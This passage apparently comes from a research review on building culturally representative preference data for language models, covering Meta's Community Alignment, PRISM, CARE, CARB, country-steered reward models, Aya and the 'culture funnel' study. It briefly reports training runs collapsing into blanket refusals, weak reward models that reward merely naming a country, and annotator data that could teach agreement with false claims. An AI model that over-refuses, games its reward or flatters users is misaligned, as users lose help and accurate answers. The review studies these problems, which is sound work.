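- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers and rewards those that the judge rates above the group's average.

Models trained with DPO or GRPO went through supervised fine-tuning first. The judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means the model did not move towards the value. The table gives win rates for the larger of two Llama models, which has 70 billion parameters, on the two values that independent draws covered worst.

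| Value and method | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Answers written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, prompt steering | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Traditional, fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Traditional, DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Traditional, GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |
| Survival, prompt steering | 43.3% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| Survival, fine-tuning | 52.2% | 60.0% | 78.4% |
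| Survival, DPO | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Survival, GRPO | 57.3% | 62.2% | 88.4% |

Using 21 models helped only a little, because most of them leaned the same way. Across both model sizes and all four values, the answers written together gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was prompt steering of the smaller model towards survival values, which moved it in the wrong direction (42.8%). Gains were also modest for secular-rational values, where win rates ran from 54% to 70%, because the original models already leaned that way.

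Some of the GRPO results are not strictly comparable. When the researchers trained models on the independent answers, some runs ended in refusals or in a model that answered "no" to almost everything. They prevented this by raising the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which also limits how much a model can learn. But for the larger model and traditional values, the researchers used the same penalty of 0.05 with both one-model datasets, and the win rate still rose from 61.6% to 79.4%.

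Because the same judge chose the preferred answers and graded the results, its errors should affect all three datasets alike. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the candidate answers limit what a model can learn. It does not show that people with traditional values would like the resulting model, since no person's choices went into it. Zhang and colleagues trained models towards a single value to find out what a model could learn from the data, and they don't recommend releasing such models.

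### The dataset that Meta released

A data-labelling company hired 3,603 annotators in the same five countries to make the choices for Community Alignment. They worked in English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Zhang and colleagues give the total as 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. The 2025 version of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reported almost 200,000, before a second round of collection that autumn.

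Each annotator read a prompt, chose among four answers and then continued the conversation with their own messages, for two to four turns in all. On the first turn, Llama wrote three deliberately different answers and one default answer. On later turns, all four were deliberately different. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. One preferred an answer because it acknowledged that children develop at their own pace. A builder can see from this explanation that the choice was about an attitude to raising children, not the length of the answer.

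The Community Alignment dataset records each person's choices separately. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, and half the annotators made 67 or more comparisons. Unlike ordinary preference pairs, these records let a developer distinguish one person's inconsistency from disagreement between people, and see whether people with a minority preference share an age group or country.

The annotators were still not typical of their countries' populations. In India, 69% were men and 74% were under 35. In the United States, 77% had completed post-secondary education or gone on to graduate study. People over 55 struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. Meta also released smaller subsets, totaling 2,215 people, that roughly match each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

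Participants also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and Meta wanted explanations in English so that it could check them. The Hindi data therefore includes no choices from people who speak Hindi but no English, though they may depend most on a chatbot that works well in Hindi.

### What Meta decided, and what "community" means

Community Alignment is a company-built dataset, because Meta made the main decisions. The word "community" in the name refers to the people whose preferences the dataset records, not to who ran the project. A contractor hired individual annotators at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. An outside advisory group commented on the plans, and participants in the small early study had some influence over which values the researchers examined.

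Annotators had most influence over the questions. Meta had Llama generate 1,146 starting prompts and told it to avoid subjects such as politics, health and human rights, which removed many of the questions on which cultures differ most. But annotators also wrote their own prompts, and Meta's instructions encouraged them to raise something important to them, such as religion, family or politics. Meta also told them to judge by personal opinion and ignore what the company might want.

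They had no such freedom with the candidate answers, which all came from one American company's model, Llama. Negatively-correlated sampling widened the choice, but only to positions that Llama could generate and express well. The evidence for the method also comes mainly from the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two dimensions are enough to show that ordinary datasets miss something, but not that the new one captures the rest. In India, annotators could work only in Hindi or English, although a quarter of them belonged to the Dravidian group, whose languages include Tamil and Telugu.

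Company control also had advantages. Lambert estimates that each comparison costs $1 to $10, so the choices alone would cost about $230,000 to $2.3 million, more than most language communities can afford. Meta also published the dataset, so a community can reuse the prompts, discard answers that misrepresent it and collect new choices.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses the Community Alignment dataset to study whether annotators favour answers that agree with the user. In 375 American comparisons where the user had made an invalid factual claim, annotators favoured the more agreeable answer 29% of the time and the less agreeable one 19% of the time. When users expressed a contested view of themselves, the pattern reversed, to 20% and 35%. These annotators did not generally prefer flattery, but a model trained on their choices might still learn to go along with some factual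 errors.

### When people write with a model's suggestions

AI suggestions can also make people's own writing more alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 randomly chosen Indians and 29 randomly chosen Americans received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept or ignore, while the others wrote without suggestions.

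Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%. Text from the model made up 53% of the Indians' essays and 42% of the Americans'. The average similarity between Indian and American essays, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A program trained to predict a writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. On the leave requests alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. People had little reason to mention national dishes or festivals in those emails, so the suggestions probably changed how they wrote as well as what they wrote about.

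Suggestions moved Indians' writing towards unaided American writing more than they moved Americans' writing towards unaided Indian writing, though both effects were small. An Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one who had suggestions wrote of family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but this hardly affected what people chose. Christmas was the subject of 3 of 24 Indian essays without suggestions and 5 of 36 with them.

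The result is less certain than it looks because the similarity test treats nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent, though each essay appears in dozens of pairs. Indians also used more of the model's text, so part of their larger shift may reflect how much of that text they accepted rather than how Western it was. Essays also became more alike within each country, as one would expect when many people use the same writing tool.

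In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) adapted the experiment with 149 people and again found that Indians relied on the suggestions more than Americans. Showing participants a chart of the AI's supposed values before they started writing reduced their reliance by an average of 20%. Most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so the chart seems to have made people write more for themselves in general. It is less clear that the chart helped them spot biased suggestions.

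A later experiment found that AI's influence on writing need not be Western. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) reports on 86 Japanese and 89 American employees who wrote emails to a boss in their own languages. Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more apologies and polite hedging, so this cultural difference had persisted through years of global software. Each participant then wrote one email with a direct AI draft and another with an indirect one. Direct drafts lowered the Japanese participants' count of markers of indirectness and politeness by 3.7 per 100 words, and indirect drafts raised the Americans' count by 4.9. Indirect drafts changed the Japanese count by only 0.2, and direct drafts changed the American count by 0.5.

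The emails shifted largely because the drafts supplied, on average, more than 85% of the final words, so a draft far from someone's usual style changed the email a lot. Sakai and colleagues also picked the drafts that differed most in style, so the shifts are probably larger than everyday use would produce. The models did adapt somewhat by themselves, writing more indirect drafts from Japanese prompts than from English ones.

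A builder who collects example answers from native speakers therefore needs to know whether they wrote the answers without AI help. If they used an AI assistant, the data may reflect the assistant's style but be labeled as the culture's. Meta removed annotators whom it suspected of using AI to write their explanations, but a volunteer project without paid auditors would find AI use much harder to police.

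## The PRISM dataset and whom its annotators represent

Meta's researchers took some of their test prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset built to show who holds which preferences. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) linked the backgrounds of 1,500 people to the scores they gave 21 language models. The University of Oxford led the data collection and analysis. Academics have no chatbot to sell or government to defend, but they usually need companies' help. Half of the paper's twelve authors worked in industry, a Meta grant supported the project, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave free access or credits.

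### Recruiting 1,500 people

The team recruited all participants on Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, and paid them £9 an hour. Participants had to be fluent in English and, according to their Prolific profiles, live in the country where they were born. For the United States and Britain, Prolific supplied samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the researchers opened a separate study for almost every country with an eligible worker and limited the places in each, so that countries with many workers would not dominate the sample.

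PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but almost half of them lived in the United States (386) or Britain (340). Between 54 and 86 lived in each of South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Chile, Israel and Canada, and no other country had more than 18 residents in the sample. Eleven participants lived in Japan and seven in South Korea, while none lived in India, China, Nigeria, Indonesia or Brazil. All of Prolific's eligible African workers lived in South Africa, so "Africa" in PRISM's results mostly means South Africans who do online piecework in English.

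### What they discussed and how they scored the answers

Participants first completed a survey about their age, gender, education, work, marital status, ethnicity, religion and English proficiency. They described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, giving 264 different answers for ethnicity and 137 for religion. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo sort these into groups, then checked the groups by hand because the model made mistakes such as classifying people who wrote "American" as white. Participants also described their values and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. A code links each person's survey to every score they gave, without revealing their name.

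Participants then moved on to six conversations, two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something that people in their community or country disagree on. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software saved the position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two answers at a time. In all, participants scored 68,371 answers in 8,011 conversations.

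A slider records how strongly someone prefers an answer, which a simple choice does not. But people use sliders differently, so one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50.

The instructions influenced participants' choice of topic as intended, and mattered more than their backgrounds. People who had to pick a controversy often raised abortion, gender or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, while those with a free choice tended towards recipes, travel and popular culture. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region, but people of very different backgrounds raised every topic. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked nearly identical questions about whether God exists. Overlaps like this let researchers compare how different people judge answers to the same question.

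### Rankings that depend on the voters

Kirk and colleagues used the scores to compare models head to head and ranked all 21, then repeated the ranking for particular groups. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans' scores were counted, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B, a small French model, rose seven places in Africa. The ranking also changed with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in free conversation, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

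The regional results are less reliable than they look. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models had a fairly even chance of ranking first. PRISM includes only 60 people born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, so chance could explain much of a seven-place change in a model's rank. The models also date from 2023, so their ranking no longer matters to anyone choosing a model today.

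Another experiment gives better evidence that the choice of annotators matters. The researchers let a group pick its favourite model, then checked how well that model suited everyone else. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the census-matched samples, as well as groups of 100 containing only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the American data, groups of men picked models that suited other people less well.

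When groups of 100 white Americans chose the model, average satisfaction across the whole American sample was slightly higher than when mixed groups chose, but non-white participants were worse off. A builder who looked only at the average would conclude that the all-white panel was better. Even the most popular model, shown beside three others picked at random, was an American participant's first choice at most 45% of the time.

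### From a sample to a culture

A dataset can contain thousands of honest choices and still misrepresent a country's preference. Suppose 80% of the annotators live in cities, compared with 35% of the country's population, and 70% of urban annotators prefer answer A to answer B, compared with 30% of rural annotators. Then 62% of the annotators prefer A, but only 44% of the country does, assuming the annotators' preferences match those of urban and rural people generally.

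Share preferring A among annotators: 0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 30% = 62%

Share preferring A in the country: 0.35 × 70% + 0.65 × 30% = 44%

A has a comfortable lead in the data even though it loses in the country as a whole, and nobody changed their mind or made a mistake. Training towards high scores would exaggerate that lead further.

The usual remedy is weighting. Each rural annotator counts 3.25 times (0.65 / 0.20) and each urban one 0.44 times (0.35 / 0.80), which brings the result back to 44%. This works if there are enough rural annotators to give a reliable figure. Suppose there are only 50 annotators, ten of them rural. The standard error, the typical gap between a random sample's result and the true share, is then:

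√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.14, or about 14 percentage points

Ten rural people could easily split 50-50 or 20-80 when the true split is 30-70, and weighting amplifies that error. The weighted national result would have a standard error of about 10 points, and A would still win by chance roughly 27% of the time. To bring the rural error down to 5 points, the builder would need about 84 rural annotators. Asking the same ten to make more comparisons would not help much, because the error comes mainly from sampling so few people.

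Weighting also assumes that the rural people in the sample resemble those outside it. A farmer's daughter who does surveys in English on a laptop may have more in common with city students than with her neighbours, and giving her answers more weight cannot recover her neighbours' opinions.

PRISM's American and British samples had some of these problems even though Prolific had matched them to the census. The researchers removed participants from overrepresented groups, which cut the usable American sample from 297 to 230. That sample still had too high a share of White people, and the British sample still had too few people over 65. For other countries, weighting is hardly possible. Seven South Koreans cannot represent the country's regions, age groups and religions, and Kirk and colleagues list no demographic question about whether participants live in a city or the countryside.

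### Who is usually missing

The instructions were in English and the conversations almost entirely so (about 99% of the dataset's text), so a Chilean who speaks only Spanish could not take part. The software also required a computer, which excluded people who use the internet only on their phones. Only 7% of participants were 65 or older, while 59% had a university degree and half described themselves as non-religious. There were 31 Muslims, 18 people who answered "spiritual", 12 Buddhists and five Hindus.

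These gaps are common even in projects that set out to be multilingual. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024), a dataset of stereotypes, used annotators who lived in the region concerned and worked in its language, such as Bengali speakers in Bangladesh. They still had to read and write English, as Meta's annotators did. A speaker of a minority language may have to know both English and the national language to take part as an annotator.

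Recruiting older people does not fully solve the problem either. In *D3CODE* (2024), a study of how people in different regions rate offensive messages, annotators over 50 were generally more likely to say they did not understand a message. If a builder discards those replies, older annotators will on average have less influence on the data than younger ones.

### Judging stereotypes from inside and outside

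Annotators who live in a region are not interchangeable with outsiders. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, collected more than 65,000 judgements from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia on pictures of everyday things such as cars, cooking pots and shopfronts. Some pictures were photographs, and others came from image models, which tended to show crude infrastructure in Africa and cobbled alleys in Europe. Annotators living in different places often disagreed about whether an exaggerated picture represented a region.

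One person from each of the three regions judged every picture. If a builder had settled disagreements by majority vote, the two annotators from other regions could have outvoted the African annotator on whether a picture looked like Africa. Hall and colleagues advise against such votes and recommend asking people both inside and outside the region.

Someone who knows Lagos only from films might accept a stereotype about it more readily than someone who shops there, because they have less to check it against, but outsiders are not always the ones who recognise a stereotype more. In *SeeGULL*, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) had language models suggest stereotypes about people from 178 countries and asked annotators which ones they recognised. Three North American annotators and two from Nigeria's region recognised the stereotype of Nigerians as scammers. Two North Americans and three annotators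 from Ireland's region recognised the stereotype of the Irish as violent. With so few annotators, these examples show only that a stereotype may be more widely recognised in either group.

The question annotators are asked also matters. Jha and colleagues asked annotators whether a belief was common in society and told them not to say whether they agreed with it. A Nigerian may recognise the stereotype of Nigerians as scammers because it has caused trouble at airports. When an annotator prefers an answer that contains a stereotype, a builder cannot tell from the preference data whether the annotator missed the stereotype, accepted it, or disliked it but found the other answer worse.

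Insiders also disagree with one another. Jha and colleagues' worldwide collection has 7,750 associations that at least one annotator called a stereotype, but all three annotators agreed on only 1,171 (15%). *AmchiBias* (2026) looked at groups within Goa, a small state on India's west coast. Its three annotators were all native Goans, from different areas and religious communities, and they disagreed about which stereotypes were valid. A builder who hired only one of them would not have seen this disagreement.

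### What local preferences did for small models

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) tested whether preferences from native speakers make models better at answering questions about a culture. Its dataset has 3,490 questions, mainly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and 31,700 answers, most from nine language models. The questions cover facts, opinions, social norms, everyday common sense, and language such as proverbs. To find things that locals take for granted, the researchers had international students write questions based on online posts about culture shock.

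Native speakers scored each answer from 1 to 10 for cultural fit. The researchers then trained four small models with DPO, using the best and worst answers to each question. GPT-4o graded the results against reference answers, and its grades closely matched those of native annotators.

| Model | Chinese, before and after | Arab, before and after | Japanese, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B (Google) | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
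| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Llama3.1-8B (Meta) | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral) | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average score rose, by as much as 29% for Llama in Chinese. General preference data unrelated to culture usually helped less, though it did just as well for Llama in Arabic (3.88). Guo and colleagues conclude that models with little cultural knowledge hardly benefit. Mistral's results support this, but Llama started almost as low in Chinese and gained more than any other model, so a low starting score does not always mean a small gain.

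Their Japanese results help answer whether a small budget should go to text or to annotators, which Iceland's experience left open. The researchers also tested versions of these models that another team had trained further on a large amount of Japanese text. That training alone raised Llama's Japanese score from 2.63 to 5.69, and adding the CARE preferences raised it to 6.01. The preferences alone raised it only to 3.11. When a model has little knowledge of a culture, text should therefore come before annotators. However, the comparison leaves out cost, and a language with little writing may not have enough text to buy.

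CARE shows less about whose preferences the models learned. Nine people did the main annotation: two Chinese, two Arabs and five Japanese. The Chinese and Arab annotators were university students, and the Japanese ones were graduates who had lived abroad. Two students cannot represent the Arab world on questions that divide Moroccans from Saudis. Additional annotators gave similar scores, but Guo and colleagues had deliberately left out highly controversial subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified, which makes agreement more likely. This approach is sensible for testing whether a model knows how to behave at a Japanese dinner, but it doesn't address the harder questions about values.

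### Whether reward models recognise a culture

A reward model with little knowledge of a culture can undo the benefit of good preference data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a test of this knowledge called CARB. For each of 8,576 prompts from ten cultures, a reward model has to pick the one suitable answer out of four. The best model, a large Qwen model acting as judge, scored 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Questions about values were the hardest, and those about safety were the easiest.

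The researchers also altered answers to find out what the scores depended on. In some answers they changed the cultural content, for instance by replacing a fact about a custom. In others they changed only the wording, the language or the explicit mention of the culture. The best reward models' scores depended mostly on the content. Weaker models' scores depended more on the surface features, so a model trained on those scores could get higher ones by naming the country often.

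A small Qwen model scored 62.6% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB. Its score rose to 75.5% when the researchers trained it with an existing method on a mixture that included CARE, and to 78.8% with their own method, so most of the improvement came from the data. However, language models wrote the answers in CARB, using a correct cultural reference for the right answers and a mismatched one for the wrong answers. A high score shows that a reward model can detect the mismatch, but not whether people in those cultures would be happy with the answer.

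### Steering reward models by country

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used PRISM to make a separate reward model for each of seven countries: the same seven that had between 54 and 86 residents. They left out the United States and Britain because they took those countries to represent majority opinion. Their method starts from a "global" reward model, trained on general preference data. It drops the pairs on which the global model already agrees with the country's participants, then gives less weight to the pairs on which it disagrees most. With r for the global model's score and β for a setting that controls how quickly the weight falls:

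weight = the smaller of 1 and e^((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β)

If β is 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.37 when the global model scores the chosen answer one point below the rejected one, and 0.05 when the gap is three points. Oh and colleagues reason that a very large disagreement is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. But it might also be the point on which the country differs most from the rest of the world, and the formula would then give it almost no weight.

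Training on each country's data clearly improved an older reward model. The global version predicted participants' choices 58.6% of the time on average, ordinary training on each country's data raised this to 62.1%, and the new method raised it to 63.4%. For Tülu 3, a newer and larger reward model, the three figures were 62.6%, 62.9% and at best 63.0%. The newer model did about as well without any country's data as the older one did with it.

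Even these differences rest on only about ten people per country, because the researchers set aside about 15% of participants for testing. On a separate test based on opinion surveys, the method raised the older model's average similarity to the public's answers from 83.0% to 89.7%. That average covers only four countries, which Oh and colleagues chose partly because the method had already worked well there.

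Training the older model only on the pairs where a country's preferences differed from the global model's predictions, without the weighting, lowered its average accuracy to 47%, which is below chance. Chileans' and Canadians' preferences mostly matched the global model's predictions, so a reward model trained only on the exceptions got the ordinary cases wrong.

Oh and colleagues warn that those exceptions "should not be interpreted as capturing authentic cultural values", which would take fieldwork among the people concerned. A Mexican participant may have disagreed with the global model because of something particular to Mexico, because the answer was too long, or because they moved the slider by mistake. The data was also in English, so the Mexican reward model learned from what some Mexicans like to read in a foreign language.

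### Sample, elders, experts or discussion

The case for a representative sample is strongest when the goal is to learn what people think, since a panel of elders or professors would substitute its own opinion for the public's. A sample also gives a say to people who would never speak up at a meeting. PRISM cannot provide such a sample for most countries, but a builder with more money and local interviewers could.

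Even with a perfect sample, if the best model is the first choice of fewer than half the population, the builder must decide whether to serve the largest group, find a compromise or let the model answer differently for different users. Kirk and colleagues recommend being open about disagreements before combining annotators' answers.

Experts are better suited than ordinary annotators to answer questions of fact. When Guo and colleagues asked native speakers whether they could answer CARE's questions without looking anything up, Japanese annotators knew 93% of the answers about everyday common sense but only 17% of those about specific cultural things such as places and works. Arab annotators knew 20% of the answers about proverbs and language. For questions like these, a folklorist or an older relative would write a better answer key than one decided by a vote among people who don't know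 the answers.

Harm is a harder case. Kirk and colleagues point out that people can prefer things that are bad for them or for others, and that their position in society may affect how well they judge harm. The group a stereotype targets is often a small part of the population, so equal votes would let everyone else decide whether the stereotype is harmful. Giving that group more weight is reasonable, though the Goan annotators show that its members may also disagree with one another.

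Elders have authority that a random sample of people lacks over matters their community has entrusted to them, such as how to tell a sacred story. On marriage or women's work, elders have their own interests at stake, and younger people may have good reasons to object. A builder who asks only elders would record the views of those who already hold power. Before annotation starts, the community should decide which subjects elders have authority over.

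PRISM's participants rated answers alone, using a slider, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that group deliberation may produce different results. In a discussion, people who hear a neighbour's reasons sometimes change their minds, and a minority can explain its view instead of simply being outvoted. But discussions take time, confident speakers can dominate them, and the organiser picks the participants and the agenda. They are better suited to writing a grading standard than to scoring 68,000 answers. A builder could have a mixed group of residents and experts draft the standard, then ask a much larger sample whether they accept it and publish the results for each group. If rural people reject a rule that the drafters thought everyone shared, the builder would find out before training a model on it.

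## The Aya dataset, written by volunteers in many languages

Unlike PRISM, the Aya project did not require participants to have fluent English or a computer. People wrote in their own languages, and 46% of users reached the project's website through a mobile browser. Cohere For AI, the research lab of the Canadian company Cohere, organised the work over about a year. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered, and that the finished dataset has 204,114 entries in 65 languages, 31 of them low-resource.

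Each entry in Aya is a prompt with an example answer. The dataset contains no comparisons between answers, so it is not preference data, and a model learns from it by imitating the answers. Like the answers that Iceland's volunteers corrected, these examples can teach a model something new. But each example shows one acceptable answer and doesn't show what other speakers would have preferred.

### Finding the volunteers

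Six regional leads, who were volunteers from the regions they covered, recruited native speakers as "language ambassadors". The ambassadors publicised the project, advised on sources of text and held group writing sessions. The project had 84 ambassadors, though some languages never had one. At first, volunteers could register only with an account on Discord, a chat service that people in some countries rarely use or cannot reach. When the lab also allowed Google accounts, registrations from several new countries jumped.

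Many volunteers wanted their language to have a place in new technology. The Telugu ambassador said that chatbots barely understood the Sathakam, a form of poetry that Indian children learn at school, so the Telugu group added as many of these poems as it could find. Some volunteers wrote entries with their grandparents. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started strongly but withdrew as civil war broke out in Myanmar.

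Anyone fluent in a language could join, but the volunteers were not representative of its speakers. More than two-thirds were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men. Many who registered contributed little. The 65 languages averaged about 25 contributors each, so at most about 1,600 people (65 × 24.75) wrote or edited entries in the finished dataset, and fewer if some worked in several languages.

### Writing, editing and scoring

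Volunteers could write a new prompt and answer, edit an existing entry, or rate someone else's edit. The rules barred them from using a language model to write new entries. The entries they could edit included a million machine-translated examples, which also showed newcomers what a prompt and answer should look like.

Volunteers wrote 68% of the dataset's entries (138,844) from scratch. Another 21% are edited versions of other volunteers' entries, and 11% are edited examples from older datasets. The lab kept both the original and the edited version of a volunteer's entry, so there are fewer distinct examples than entries, about 160,000.

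Volunteers checked one another's work. They gave existing entries a thumbs up or down before editing them, and rated edits from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (much better). Halfway through the project, the lab began to rank volunteers by a score based on these ratings:

Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + A × C

Here E is the number of edits a volunteer made, Q is their average rating, C is the number of new entries, and A is the share of those entries that reviewers approved. Someone with 100 edits rated 4.5 on average and 200 new entries, 80% of them approved, scores 1.5 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 310. Edits rated 3 or lower on average earn nothing. But someone who wrote 1,000 new entries with 40% approved would score 400, so a volunteer could climb the leaderboard through quantity alone.

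The lab also urged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers grew longer after the score appeared, and volunteers who edited other people's answers made them 40% longer on average. Singh, Vargus and colleagues found that reviewers tended to approve of longer entries, but the correlation was weak (0.27) and the reviewers had read the same advice. A model that imitates Aya will learn to write long answers whether or not speakers of a language like them.

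Reviewers approved about 81% of the new entries, compared with about 50% of those from xP3, an earlier multilingual dataset. The Aya dataset still contains some flawed entries. One person submitted 3,684 entries in English, Somali and Arabic, and at least some of them contained only a passage of text and its continuation, with no question or instruction.

### Languages that depend on a few people

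Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, has 14,597 entries, while Kurdish has 79. The lab dropped any language with fewer than 50 entries. Volunteers working on Asian languages supplied 59% of all contributions, and those working on African languages supplied 27%.

The work was also uneven within languages. Half the languages had 15 contributors or fewer. In 12 languages, five people or fewer wrote everything, and Zulu and Sindhi each had a single contributor. Peer review could do little for those two, since nobody else wrote or edited anything in them.

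Even a count of contributors can overstate the variety. One way to adjust for unequal effort is to add up the squares of each person's share of the work and divide 1 by the total. If 15 people contribute equally, the result is 15. If one of them writes 60% of the entries and the other 14 split the rest evenly, it is:

1 / (0.6² + 14 × 0.0286²) ≈ 2.7

Such a dataset is about as varied as one by three people who each did a third of the work.

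As with Iceland's 40 volunteers, this matters little for grammar but more for manners. Yoruba, Javanese and Japanese have different forms of address for people of different standing, and the lab let each volunteer decide how formal an answer should be. In a language with one contributor, a model can copy only that person's habits. The range of subjects narrows in the same way. Singh, Vargus and colleagues warn that the French entries might cover French history and food in detail but contain little about Québec, Togo or Senegal.

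A developer can limit how many entries by any one person go into training, but in Zulu that would discard nearly all the entries. For languages like Zulu, Aya is better evidence of how the language works than of what its speakers think.

The volunteers' writing is also a small part of what the lab released. The Aya Collection has 513 million examples in 114 languages, about 2,500 times as many as the Aya dataset. The lab made these examples by translating existing datasets and fitting others into templates that fluent speakers wrote.

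### The safety and preference data

The lab later paid native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that might draw harmful answers from a model. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) describes the 7,419 prompts collected. The writers labelled a harm "global" if people anywhere would recognise it, such as a request for help with suicide, and "local" if recognising it required knowledge of a culture. In one Filipino prompt, the writer asked why the Badjao should not be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out, and a reader unaware of that might miss the insult. Local harms made up 49% of the Filipino prompts but only 19% of the Arabic ones. The difference may partly reflect how the writers in each language understood the label.

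These prompts have no answers, so the researchers had to create preference data from them. They took 100 prompts per language and had Command R+, a Cohere model, write variations. Command R+ and one of the lab's Aya models then answered each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the better answer. For general subjects, the researchers translated prompts and preferred answers from UltraFeedback, an English preference dataset. Command R+ then wrote a second answer to each prompt, and GPT-4 again chose between the two.

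Training a small Aya model on a mixture of both kinds of data cut its harmful answers by about 55%. Training only on local harms reduced global harms even more than training on global harms did, which suggests that culturally specific prompts can also make a model safer in general. The researchers also used GPT-4 to classify answers as harmful in these tests, though they compared its classifications with people's. Native speakers defined the harms, but an American company's model determined which responses counted as good. If Filipinos disagreed with GPT-4 about how to answer the question about the Badjao, the preference data would not show it.

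### What the Culture Funnel study found

Two years after Aya, Sahu and colleagues at the same lab found that most post-training data contains much less cultural content than web text does. They call this narrowing the "culture funnel". They used Command A, a Cohere model, to label the 5.6 million items they analysed.

| Data | Use in training | Text that the model labelled | Share with cultural content |
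|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | Imitation | Prompts that volunteers wrote from scratch | 68% |
| CulturaX | First training on web text | Whole documents | 65% |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences | Prompts | 18% |
| Dolci Instruct | Following instructions | Prompts | 12% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | Prompts | Under 1% |

Much of the narrowing comes from a change in subject matter. Mathematics, which is seldom tied to a particular culture, makes up 42% of the instruction data and 89% of the reasoning data. But based on the published figures, giving the instruction data the same mix of subjects as the web text would raise its cultural share only from 12% to about 26%, still far below the web text's 65%. Within the humanities alone, the cultural share falls from 88% in the web text to 49% in the instruction data.

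The method may account for part of the remaining gap. A web document can be thousands of words long, with many chances to mention a place or custom, whereas a prompt may be one line. A question about how to plan a wedding has no cultural content, but the answer may have a lot. Sahu and colleagues reasonably assume that a cultural prompt will get a cultural answer, but an ordinary prompt can get one too. They also took 10,000 documents from most languages and 100,000 from English, so 65% is not the share for the web as a whole. The narrowing is also uneven, since the preference data has a higher share than the instruction data.

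The labels are also uncertain. The people who checked them often disagreed, and for prompts in traditional Chinese, the model's agreement with the human majority was only 0.11 out of 1. All the prompts in this check came from Aya, so it provides little evidence of the model's accuracy on web pages or mathematics problems.

Cohere also has an interest in the result. Its lab ran the study, its model labelled the data, and its own dataset ranked first. In August 2026 the company presented the work by Sahu and colleagues as a reason to move from multilingual to multicultural AI, which is close to what it sells. Aya's high share is unsurprising because the lab had asked volunteers to write about their language, history and region. The precise percentages are less trustworthy than the contrast with mathematics-heavy reasoning data, which is too large for labelling errors to explain. The researchers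 are releasing the labels for others to check.

When Sahu and colleagues added a dataset's languages one at a time, starting with English, the share of cultural content soon stopped rising, while the number of places mentioned kept growing. Translation alone does not even add places, because a problem about trains leaving Chicago is still about Chicago after it is translated into Swahili. A government or company that wants cultural content therefore has to pay for new writing or find people willing to donate it.

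### Labels as a substitute for new data

The researchers also tested a cheaper remedy, which was to add labels to a general dataset. They kept all the data because selecting only the cultural items had barely helped. They translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages, labeled the data by culture, place, subject and task, and trained a small model, Tiny Aya, with and without the labels. They left out about half the labels at random so that the model would not depend on them.

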